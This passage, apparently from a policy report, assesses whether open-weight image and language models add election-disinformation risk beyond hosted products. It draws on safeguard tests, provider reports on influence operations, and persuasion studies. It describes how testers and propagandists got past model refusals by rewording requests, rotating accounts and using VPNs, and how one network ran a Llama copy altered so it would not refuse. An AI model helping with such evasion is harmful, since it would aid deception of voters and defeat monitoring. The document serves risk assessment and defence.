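Older open models often produced worse pictures, as the ratings of Stable Diffusion XL and Z-Image Turbo showed. A 2024 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, suggests how much quality mattered. In the test, DreamStudio, a hosted service for the open-weight Stable Diffusion generators, rarely refused a request for a false election picture. But it produced a realistic and misleading one in only 35 per cent of test runs, because many of its pictures contained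 obvious errors.

By the formula in the previous section, raising the share of usable drafts from 35 to 70 per cent would halve the cost of each usable picture, even if the price per draft stayed the same. An open generator that makes fewer mistakes can therefore matter, even though open models could already make fake photographs in 2024.

### Hosted products

Researchers have been getting false election pictures from hosted products since at least 2024. That year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 40 requests about the US presidential election and tried each on four products, for a total of 160 runs. Half the requests were for pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, and half were for pictures about voting, such as ballots in a rubbish bin. The researchers tried each request as written, then reworded it to get past the safeguards. They counted a run as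 a failure if the product made a picture that matched the request and at least two of three researchers found it realistic and misleading.

The products failed in 41 per cent of runs, but the rate varied widely between products and subjects. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

| Product | Voting | Candidates | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft's Image Creator | 75% | 0% | 38% |
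| DreamStudio | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 55% | 0% | 28% |

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every request for a picture of a candidate but allowed more than half of the requests for images about voting. Their filters probably detected politicians more easily than deception, since a picture of ballots in a bin needs no famous name or face. Every provider except DreamStudio's had an election-specific rule at the time, so a written policy is poor evidence of which images a product will generate.

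NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, also found large differences between providers in August 2024. It wrote 20 requests based on claims it had already shown to be false. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, made pictures that could support the false claims in 16 cases, Midjourney in nine and OpenAI's DALL-E in two.

Some of the stricter providers later relaxed their rules. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes an October 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all fifteen and ChatGPT about half, while OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restricted. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest in the Tow Center's testing until a release that month allowed realistic pictures of Biden, Trump and others. In December, NewsGuard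 tested Google's new Nano Banana Pro generator on 30 false claims, and it produced a picture for every one.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested AI tools between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, who runs the centre's elections work, described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2026), published as *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers asked chatbots to write 100 image requests illustrating familiar conspiracy theories about US elections, to show that someone could do this at scale. Most chatbots refused, but Grok wrote the list, and every tool the researchers then used made at least some deceptive material from it. The fakes included a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were not eligible and a picture of an invented raid on people registering to vote.

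In October the centre repeated the tests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company. Two of the generators made convincing fakes easier to create than in the spring, and the others changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

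Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting, which it had refused to do in April, though it garbled some of the text. ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes in the spring but now consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons.

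A generator can respond differently to the same request, so the executive order alone is weak evidence that Meta relaxed its rules. The change to ChatGPT is better supported because OpenAI announced it. The 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) states that requests for pictures of election interference, or for pictures that might discourage voting, now produce stylised illustrations.

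In a NewsGuard test from the same month, OpenAI's new image generator made pictures spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 per cent of cases (*Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, 2026). This seems to contradict the improvement, but both findings can be right, because the cartoon rule covers interference with voting and may not cover an embarrassing false picture of a candidate. If so, OpenAI's safeguards had reversed since 2024, when ChatGPT Plus refused to make images of the candidates but did make images of ballots.

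NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reports that in a December test, ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, carrying false claims about European leaders. In an earlier test, which Notebookcheck described in August, ChatGPT imitated the German news brands Tagesschau, Bild and Correctiv but not the New York Times or the BBC. A safeguard that works for American subjects may therefore not work for Hungarian ones.

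NewsGuard sells services to AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in finding failures, but the Brennan Center's results are similar. The tests strongly support the sceptic's claim that hosted products make convincing fakes. The most permissive product matters more than the average, because anyone can try several products or combine them. Ahmed describes one generator that left an incriminating detail out of a picture, and a rival that restored it.

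The argument has weaker support for large campaigns. A test with 30 or 160 requests shows that a product can make a fake, but not that somebody could make 10,000 without the provider noticing. The chatbots that helped the Brennan Center's researchers work out how to make false material convincing later refused to write 100 image requests, which suggests that safeguards may be stricter for bulk requests than for single ones.

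The comparison also goes out of date as hosted products change. An open generator released in late 2026 adds less risk than it would have in 2024, when the comparison was with that year's DALL-E, partly because hosted products have since loosened their restrictions. If every provider switched to producing only cartoons, the same open generator would add more risk.

### Manual editing

People were deceiving voters with pictures and video long before AI could generate them. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* cites a manipulated video from 2020 that went viral and made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. Some people don't need pictures to deceive voters. In its review of the 2024 US election, PolitiFact points out that prominent people with large followings easily spread false claims in speeches, interviews and posts.

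Manual editing can replace AI generation more easily for some fakes than for others. With a word processor and some patience, many people could fake a passable government memo or newspaper front page, so a generator mainly saves them time. A realistic photograph of a police raid that never happened takes much more skill to make by hand.

How much work a generator saves also depends on the number of fakes. Suppose a skilled editor needs half an hour to make a convincing false picture. A generator would save almost nothing for a campaign that wants one picture, but 10,000 pictures would take the editor 5,000 hours. Muse Image, the hosted generator priced earlier at $10 per 1,000 pictures, could make 20,000 for $200. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours, and if half were usable, the campaign would have its 10,000. So for bulk production, the fact that people can already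 make fakes by hand doesn't support the sceptic. But the saving comes from a product that is already on sale, and an assessor shouldn't attribute it to an open generator released later.

Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, automated phone calls imitating Biden's voice urged people not to vote. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). AI probably made the scheme easier, since doing the same by hand would have taken a good impressionist or a lot of editing, but a cheaper model could have saved at most $1.

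### How equal ability can carry different risk

The sceptic is right that a cheaper model that only matches existing ones adds no new kind of output. But it may still affect how much people produce, who can afford to produce it, and whether anyone can stop them.

As the earlier cost examples showed, cheaper generation adds few captions when people still review every draft, but it can add many videos. Whether an actor can afford a model depends on whether it now fits on a computer the actor owns. A model's scores on ability tests don't show how much output it would add or whether the actor can afford it, and they show even less about control.

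Suppose two image generators, Alder and Birch, make equally convincing pictures. Alder is a hosted model, and Birch is an open-weight model that runs on a gaming graphics card. A group that owns such a card wants 10,000 false pictures. Alder's provider refuses a fifth of the group's requests, puts an invisible watermark on every picture, and closes each account after an average of 500 pictures.

Alder and Birch would get the same score on a quality test. With Alder, the group would have to send 12,500 requests and would lose about 20 accounts. Getting around the bans would take 10 to 40 hours, at the half hour to two hours per ban that Musser assumed. With Birch, the group would face no bans, the pictures would carry no mark unless the group added one, and nobody else would have a record of them.

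But if Alder's provider never noticed the group, there would be no bans. Using Alder would then mean little more than sending some extra requests, though the provider would still have its records and the pictures would still carry the mark. The extra risk from Birch therefore depends on how well Alder's provider enforces its rules.

### What hosted safeguards are worth

The main reply to the sceptic is that the provider of a hosted model can detect misuse and ban the people responsible, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do. The table compares what each can do after release.

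| Safeguard | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or altering requests | The provider sets the rules for all users and can change them at any time | Whoever runs the copy decides |
| Marking the output | The provider can mark every picture | The mark is optional for whoever runs the copy |
| Monitoring and bans | The provider can review use and close accounts | The developer sees nothing, though a company hosting a copy could monitor its own customers |
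| Correcting a weakness | One update reaches everyone | Older copies stay in use |

People can remove the safeguards built into an open-weight model, and the developer can't restore them on copies already downloaded.

OpenAI says it monitors for election interference and coordinated deception, and restricts or closes the accounts responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported banning influence operations. The sceptic can answer that providers often fail to stop misuse, and the tests above contain many failures. Even the strictest product in the Tow Center's comparison sometimes failed. CJR reports that Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-made media, created deepfakes on Sora within a day of the app's release.

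But these tests measure only refusals. If a provider let a picture through and banned the account an hour later, a short test wouldn't show the ban. Outsiders can't count the campaigns a provider misses, so nobody knows what share it catches. A low share would deter few people, because Musser calculated that occasional bans cost a large campaign far less than it saves by using a model.

Hosted providers can at least correct their mistakes. Ahmed writes that in the spring a slower version of ChatGPT refused to remove a label marking a fake Homeland Security memo as fictional, but a faster version removed it. By October OpenAI had fixed this, and the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo while the slower one refused. No developer could have made that correction on every copy of an open-weight model. But hosted providers can also weaken their safeguards, and in the Brennan Center's rerun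 more companies had weakened them than had strengthened them.

Marks on pictures help only when someone checks for them with the right tool. In June 2026, PolitiFact (2026) investigated a picture that supposedly showed a Californian stuffing a ballot box. It had Gemini's logo in one corner, and when the fact-checkers uploaded it to Gemini, the chatbot found an invisible Google watermark. By October, Gemini's pictures no longer had a visible watermark, although EconoTimes notes that the invisible one remained. A fact-checker could still trace such a picture, but a voter who saw it would now have less warning.

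Most people won't make that check, and a chatbot may mislead those who ask it instead. In the Brennan Center's tests, most chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated pictures, including their own. They still failed after a Californian law on marking and detecting such pictures took effect in August. Norden told Hendrix that the law doesn't require one company's marks to be readable by another company's tools. OpenAI has since added Google's invisible watermark to its pictures and opened a public page for checking them, but it accepts that such tools are not a complete solution.

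Publishing a model's weights therefore gives up safeguards that work some of the time. If a provider refuses few requests and bans few people, the main loss may be the records and marks that help investigators afterwards. An equally good open model would remove a real obstacle when a provider enforces its rules well, as OpenAI apparently did in October for pictures of election fraud. That obstacle matters less if a less strict hosted product makes the same picture, but that product's provider could still notice a campaign that uses it.

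### When the argument succeeds and when it fails

For a particular actor and output, the argument that the capability already exists succeeds if all of these conditions hold:

- An older model, product or manual method does the specific task about as well, in the language the campaign needs.
- The actor can already run it, pay for it or do the work by hand in the time available.
- Something other than generation limits the campaign, such as reviewing drafts, maintaining accounts or finding an audience.
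- The older option is about as hard to monitor, trace and block as the new one.

If a release fails any one of these conditions, the claim that it adds nothing is wrong, although the added risk may still be small. An open model that newly fits on an ordinary laptop can fail the second condition, even if larger models could already do the same work years ago. A much cheaper video generator can fail the third, and an open copy of a well-policed hosted product can fail the fourth.

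A new sparse captioning model would probably meet all four conditions for a contractor who already runs a dense open model that writes equally good captions. Both models are open, so no provider can intervene in the use of either, and the contractor's staff still have to review the captions. By contrast, a small group that owns a suitable graphics card would gain from an open-weight video generator even if it were only as good as a strictly monitored hosted one. The group could already order a convincing clip from the hosted service, but with the open model it could make hundreds without a provider refusing a request, closing an account or keeping a record.

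## Checking the prediction against known influence operations

The small group with the open video generator is hypothetical, but we can test the reasoning behind it against real operations. If propagandists lacked money and freedom from supervision, they should be moving from hosted models to cheap open ones. The operators with the least money should switch to cut costs, while those banned by providers should switch to avoid supervision.

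To check the prediction, an assessor can record the same facts about each known influence operation: who ran it, what it produced, whether the model was hosted or open, how much material there was and how far it spread. Investigators often describe the spread with the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale. Content in Category One stays within a single community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The ratings are based on where material appeared, so they don't show whether anyone believed it.

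### Twelve operations side by side

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that used its Claude models. The last row of the table covers CopyCop, a Russian network that the security company Recorded Future has followed since 2024.

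| Operator | What the model helped produce | Model | Scale | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operatives in Latin America ("Dark Clark") | Internal reports, some fake documents | Hosted | One front research centre | Category Five |
| Iranian operatives ("Bogus Bylines") | Articles and comments | Hosted | Nearly 100 articles | Articles placed under seven fake journalists' names |
| Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | Hosted | Daily output | Category Four |
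| French advertising agency | News articles | Hosted | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Category Two |
| Istanbul technology company, targeting Malaysia | Software for fake accounts, articles, dossiers | Hosted | About 1,000 accounts | Category Two |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles and broadcast text | Hosted | Four Claude accounts | From 2,000 views of one post to live broadcast |
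| Three Iranian state institutions | Plans, manuals, posts | Hosted | More than 100 channels | Category Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Headlines, stories, image requests | Hosted | 1,500 headlines, 300 stories | Category Three |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Chats in a real activist's name, posts | Hosted | At least four media staff | Category Two |
| One marketer in Kenya | Posts | Hosted | Batches of 50 | Category One |
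| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, UN testimony, posts | Hosted | About 300 accounts | Category Three |
| CopyCop | News articles | Open | Over 300 sites in 2025 | High engagement for selected stories |

The prediction appears to fail, because eleven of the twelve used a hosted model, including the individuals in Bangladesh and Kenya, who probably had the least money.

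They have little financial reason to switch. If the French agency's articles averaged 1,000 tokens each, generating all 8,913 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheap open model priced earlier, would have cost about $2.40, not counting the cost of processing the news stories used as input. At fifty times that price, the bill would be about $120. Registering 70 web addresses at, say, $10 each would have cost the agency $700.

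Supervision caused the operators more trouble, but they tolerated it. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get round usage limits and avoid detection. If setting up each account took as long as Musser assumed it takes to get round a ban, the 29 accounts took between 15 and 58 hours of work, which an open model would have saved. Claude is not available in Iran, so the Iranian institutions used foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location.

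Banned operators have also returned to hosted services. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing firm, that the company had exposed a year earlier. The operators had returned to ChatGPT and were making videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after OpenAI tipped it off about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

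Refusals changed some of the material but didn't drive the operators away, apparently because rewording was less trouble than switching models. In the Central African Republic, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The company behind the Malaysian operation bargained for milder wording when Claude turned down a request.

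The Chinese cases fit the prediction least well. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, whose operators prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese to write posts against building data centres in the United States. Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models, so these operators had capable alternatives in their own language and still used an American hosted product. They may also have used open models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), operators increasingly combine several models, so one provider sees only part of the work.

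Operators may choose hosted models partly because of the kind of work they need done. Several operators in Anthropic's report wanted help with office work as much as with propaganda. The Iranian institutions had Claude write operating manuals and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. In the Central African Republic, the operator used it to draft employment contracts and recommend which staff to dismiss. The Malaysian operation needed software for running its fake accounts. A small open model that can write a passable caption may do these jobs badly, which is a reason to prefer the best hosted model even when an open one is free.

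Most of the recorded material was also text. The pictures were mainly profile photographs for people who did not exist, though the Iranian opposition operation also used animated spokespeople designed to look like ordinary Iranians. The operator in Bangladesh had Claude write about 1,500 image prompts, which Anthropic thinks probably went to other companies' image generators. These cases are therefore better evidence about language models than about cheap vision-language models, and none includes anything like the bulk captioning of old flood photographs.

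### An operation that runs its own model

CopyCop fits the prediction better. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the network to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The network rewrites real news stories with a pro-Russian slant and publishes them on websites that imitate local newspapers. Between January and September 2025 it set up more than 300 of these sites, including at least 141 aimed at France.

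Recorded Future judges it very likely that the network generates its articles with a model on its own servers. At a public event in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama, meaning a copy altered so that it no longer refused requests. A television interview later showed some of Dougan's code, which called a program for running models locally. Some of the published articles also contained model-generated text about the model itself, including the date when its knowledge ended. From this evidence, Recorded Future named two likely candidates, both altered versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. We can be much more confident that the network ran its own model than about which of the two it used.

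By the memory rule, a model of that size needs 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, or 4 GB at 4 bits, so it would run on a good laptop. But the GRU reportedly helped pay for the servers, so price was probably not the reason for choosing the model. At the Moscow event, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news", and he wanted to train some without what he regarded as Western bias. CopyCop therefore supports the prediction about control but not the one about cost.

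Running its own model also lowered the quality of the network's articles. Altering a model to stop it refusing can make it worse at following other instructions, and Recorded Future thinks this probably affected CopyCop. One of its sites published an "exclusive" about Russian military plans that ended with a leftover line of model output describing the rewrite as clear and concise. Anyone reading the article before publication would have caught this, so the network's bulk text evidently received little human review. Open models have improved a great deal since Llama 3 came out in 2024, and an operator starting in late 2026 would probably leave fewer such traces.

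The network attracted readers with carefully made fabrications rather than its bulk articles. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished rewritten news, which made them look like working newspapers in case the network needed them later. The stories that spread used forged documents, fake interviews with whistleblowers, and deepfakes such as a video of a teenager accusing Armenia's prime minister of abuse. Recorded Future believes that the Moscow think tank prepared most of this targeted material, and sympathetic influencers then passed it on. These stories regularly drew high engagement from real users and sometimes entered mainstream political debate.

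Without its language model, CopyCop would lose most of the rewritten news that makes its sites look genuine, but it would keep the forgeries and the influencers. Better image and video generators could matter more to it. Some of its newer videos carry the logo and graphics of an invented French broadcaster. Recorded Future notes that two other Russian operations, Operation Overload and Doppelgänger, imitate the look of real news organisations.

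### More output without a matching audience

Case reports can't show how common AI has become across all operations. The European External Action Service, the European Union's diplomatic service, found AI in about a quarter of the foreign operations it recorded in 2025. This figure doesn't depend on a provider's logs, but it includes an operation whether AI made one picture or every article, and it doesn't separate open models from hosted ones. It is also probably too low, because investigators can miss well-written AI text. Even so, AI had become a common tool by 2025, though operations could still run without it.

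A peer-reviewed study found that DCWeekly, a news site, published more articles after it adopted AI. Recorded Future (2024) links DCWeekly to CopyCop through the site's reported owner, Dougan, who has denied that other sites in the network were part of a Russian operation. The study is better evidence than an operator's claims about its own output, because anyone can count published articles. But it compares only one site before and after adoption, and the site might also have gained money or staff at the time. More articles also do not necessarily bring more readers.

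Output and reach have little relation in the provider reports. The French agency published the most articles of any operation in the table, in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The Russian operation in Latin America has the highest rating in the table but used AI for very little of its public material. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that this was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content.

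The operators relied on people instead. Their front, the Social Research Center, posed as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their original research. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and this handful of forgeries, backed by a credible institution, spread further than thousands of automatically generated articles.

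The Iranian operation also depended on looking credible to editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the operation used seven invented Western journalists to place its articles. A few paid writers could have produced a hundred articles without AI. A model may have helped the operation write fluent English, but a tenfold fall in the model's price would not have persuaded another editor to accept an article.

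Another Russian operation, which OpenAI described in August 2026, put a lot of work into appearing credible but still reached relatively small audiences. It used ChatGPT to write social media posts advertising the website of a fake think tank with a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the think tank listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, though none of them had heard of it.

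Operations most often reached a real audience through a channel that already had one. In Anthropic's report, the widest authentic reach came through state media, including FM radio, shortwave and television. The operator in the Central African Republic wrote for a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded in 2017. More than two years before Anthropic's report, Michigan Public (2024) quoted OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo as saying that AI helps operators with volume and translation, but that they will struggle without "distribution systems" that put the material in front of people credibly.

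Some of the figures for reach are unreliable. The Latin American operation's claims of success come from reports to the boss by operators who had a strong incentive to exaggerate. The Malaysian platform's own figures showed millions of views, but it also sold artificial views. Ratings can also be misleading. The Bangladesh operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them.

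### From the 2024 election to the 2026 midterms

The American elections of 2024 and 2026 allow a rough comparison. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) describes how 2024 was expected to be the "first AI election". Experts had warned that deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud could flood voters, and American intelligence officials released reports on foreign operations that were already experimenting with AI.

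The supply of material did grow. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reported that 120 new CopyCop websites were registered in three days that May. It also found that social media users had done little to spread the network's AI-generated articles. PolitiFact's review of the election noted that prominent people could easily spread false claims themselves. A cheaper model would not have made much difference to either finding, since CopyCop already had plenty of articles but few readers, and prominent people already had audiences.

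By 2026 the tools were better and the safeguards on several hosted image generators were looser, as the Brennan Center's tests showed, but the known operations aimed at Americans had not obviously become more successful. The network the French agency described had the United States among its main targets but built no real following there. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) found no sign that the two Chinese groups the company had banned had shifted public opinion.

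The defences may have weakened in the meantime. Sources in DiMolfetta (2026), *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, describe declining cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubts that US election security can adapt as fast as foreign capabilities are growing.

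These assessments predate the November vote, so they are evidence of what operators could do but not of what they achieved. The decline in cooperation also makes the two elections harder to compare. If agencies and companies share fewer leads, they will expose fewer operations, so a low number of reported operations in 2026 could mean either that little happened or that fewer people were looking. An assessor should wait for reviews of the whole campaign and check whether the investigators had as much access as in 2024.

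### What the published record leaves out

The table lists eleven operations that used hosted models and only one that used an open model, but this gap reflects who keeps records more than which models propagandists use. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own logs and publish some of what they find. Nobody has logs for a model run on a private computer, so outsiders learn of its use only through mistakes, leaks or an operator who talks. CopyCop's operator talked about it on television, and its websites published the model's mistakes. A more careful operator with a better model might have left no sign of which model it used.

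A simple calculation shows how much this selection bias can distort the record. If 50 operations used hosted models and 50 used open ones, and providers exposed a fifth of the hosted operations while outside investigators identified the model in 2 per cent of the open ones, the record would show ten hosted cases and one open case. That is almost the ratio in the table. If 30 of the hosted operations then switched to open models, the same detection rates would give four hosted cases and one or two open ones, so hosted models would still seem more common even though 80 of the 100 operations used open ones.

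The providers' choice of cases adds a second distortion. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found, not typical misuse. That favours elaborate operations and probably leaves out many small ones, such as a volunteer who writes a few dozen false captions, even though cheaper models should matter most to small groups and individuals.

Early bans also make operations that use hosted models look less successful. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience, whereas CopyCop continued for years after Recorded Future first wrote about it. Some of the banned operations would have failed anyway, but nobody knows how many.

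Providers also see only part of an operation. Anthropic can watch someone build one, but has to rely on public sources once the content is published. Researchers who start from the published material can measure its spread, but usually have to guess which model was used. Cases in which both kinds of investigator worked together are therefore especially useful, such as the operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that had been investigating the radio station. Outsiders had found this operation without a provider's logs, and it turned out to use a hosted model.

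### What an assessor can still infer

CopyCop shows that serious operators can find open models useful, even an 8-billion-parameter model that was far from the best available. In the eleven other cases, operators could have downloaded a model but stayed with hosted ones or returned to them, despite bans, country blocks and refusals.

Operators are unlikely to have left hosted services in large numbers by autumn 2026, because providers should eventually have run out of new cases if they had. OpenAI reported new cases in June, August and October 2026, and Anthropic found its nine in about nine months. Operators could still be leaving gradually, since the total number of operations using AI may have grown at the same time.

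The finding that output and reach are only weakly linked is better supported than any count of models. It appears both in the operations that providers exposed and in CopyCop, which outsiders exposed, so the providers' selection of cases can't be the whole explanation. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. Case reports are poorly suited to settling that question because they seldom compare people who saw the material with a similar group who didn't.

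These reports are not enough to determine what share of operations use open models, or whether that share is rising. An assessor who keeps a table like the one above should therefore add a column for how each case was discovered, and list unidentified models as "unknown" instead of assuming they were hosted.

For a newly released open model such as the imaginary Heron, a lack of reported misuse in the first few months is almost no evidence that it is safe, because most misuse would leave no record. If investigators traced Heron's characteristic errors to several small groups that had published little before its release, that would suggest the release had given them a new ability. A single state-funded network that replaced its old model with Heron would be much weaker evidence of this.

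## Judging whether more content changes more minds

If investigators traced Heron's errors to several small groups, they would know that those groups were publishing more, but not whether the material had changed anyone's mind. People have to see the material and find it convincing, and cheaper production doesn't guarantee either.

### Whether people want more false stories

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Extra supply would spread only if false stories were scarce or people wanted more than they could find, and neither seems likely. False stories are plentiful and mostly free, yet the average internet user reads very few. A small, very active minority reads most of them, and its members tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Attention is also limited, so new posts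 on a subject mostly compete with existing ones.

Better fakes would not necessarily change this, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see them. AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more often. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that, for misinformation to gain the advantage, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news.

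Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, returned to the argument after the 2024 elections, in which the large effects many people had predicted did not appear. They stress that mass persuasion is hard by any method. One campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and barely affected them.

The demand argument is weaker in some settings. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. Simon and Altay also acknowledge that AI content could have more effect in a "data void", where little other information is available. For example, if no newspaper covers a village, residents might find nothing to contradict a false report that their polling station has closed.

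*Industrialized Deception* (2026) raises a different objection, that checking a claim now costs far more than generating one. Extra content could therefore burden fact-checkers even if the public reads no more of it. The specialists surveyed for the paper also fear "epistemic fragmentation", but the survey recorded their opinions and did not measure an effect. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) supports the sceptics' view and predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them.

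### Whether a better model writes a more persuasive message

Most experiments measure how content affects people who have read it, not whether people want it. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 language models write 720 short arguments about ten American policy issues. They then assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these arguments, read one by a human writer, or join a control group that read none. An argument from a model of the study's average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its position.

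Larger models were more persuasive, but with diminishing returns. In the planned analysis, persuasion rose by about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in a model's active parameters (1.26 points per unit of natural logarithm). A curve that levels off sooner fitted the data slightly better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, was not significantly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, two of the best hosted models at the time.

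The smallest models may have been less persuasive because their messages were often unreadable, off topic or arguing for the wrong side. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for these failures, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, model size mattered much less. The best models already scored full marks on these basic requirements, so they had no room to improve on them.

The result supports the worry about access, because someone with a laptop can generate messages nearly as persuasive as those from the best hosted models. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier version of the study, warned that this could let a wider range of people run influence campaigns. But small open models had reached that level by spring 2024, so one released in late 2026 can add little to the persuasiveness of a short English argument. It could add more in a language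 that older small models write badly.

### When the model can answer back

Models are more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed politics with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the GPT-4o effect remained a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or personally tailored messages over a generic one. However, the advantage in the British experiments was only about three percentage points, which is hard to detect without a very large sample.

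Extra training for persuasion could make up for a model's small size. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model score at least twelve replies at each turn and pick the most promising. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Cheaper inference matters more here than for single messages, since the small model writes at least a dozen replies for each one it sends. However, the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, so the method still depended on a hosted product.

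The most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims and got more of them wrong. But the false claims did not seem to help, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to use invented information.

Newer models have also been more persuasive than some human campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models and found that conversations with them raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points on average, against 13.5 for a video advertisement. The video lasted a minute at most, while the median conversation had seven turns, so people also spent more time with the chatbots.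 *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions.

In all of these experiments, the AI models produced only text, mostly arguments about policy. A false photograph works differently, by appearing to prove that something happened. The results therefore can't show how much a cheaper image or video generator would add to a campaign's influence.

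### Getting people to listen

Survey participants are paid for their attention, but a campaign has to attract its own audience. In their 2025 study, Chen, Kalla and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which led to 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for computing. They estimated a cost of $74 per persuaded voter, assuming that one in 20 conversations won a vote. Free computing would have reduced that to $73.

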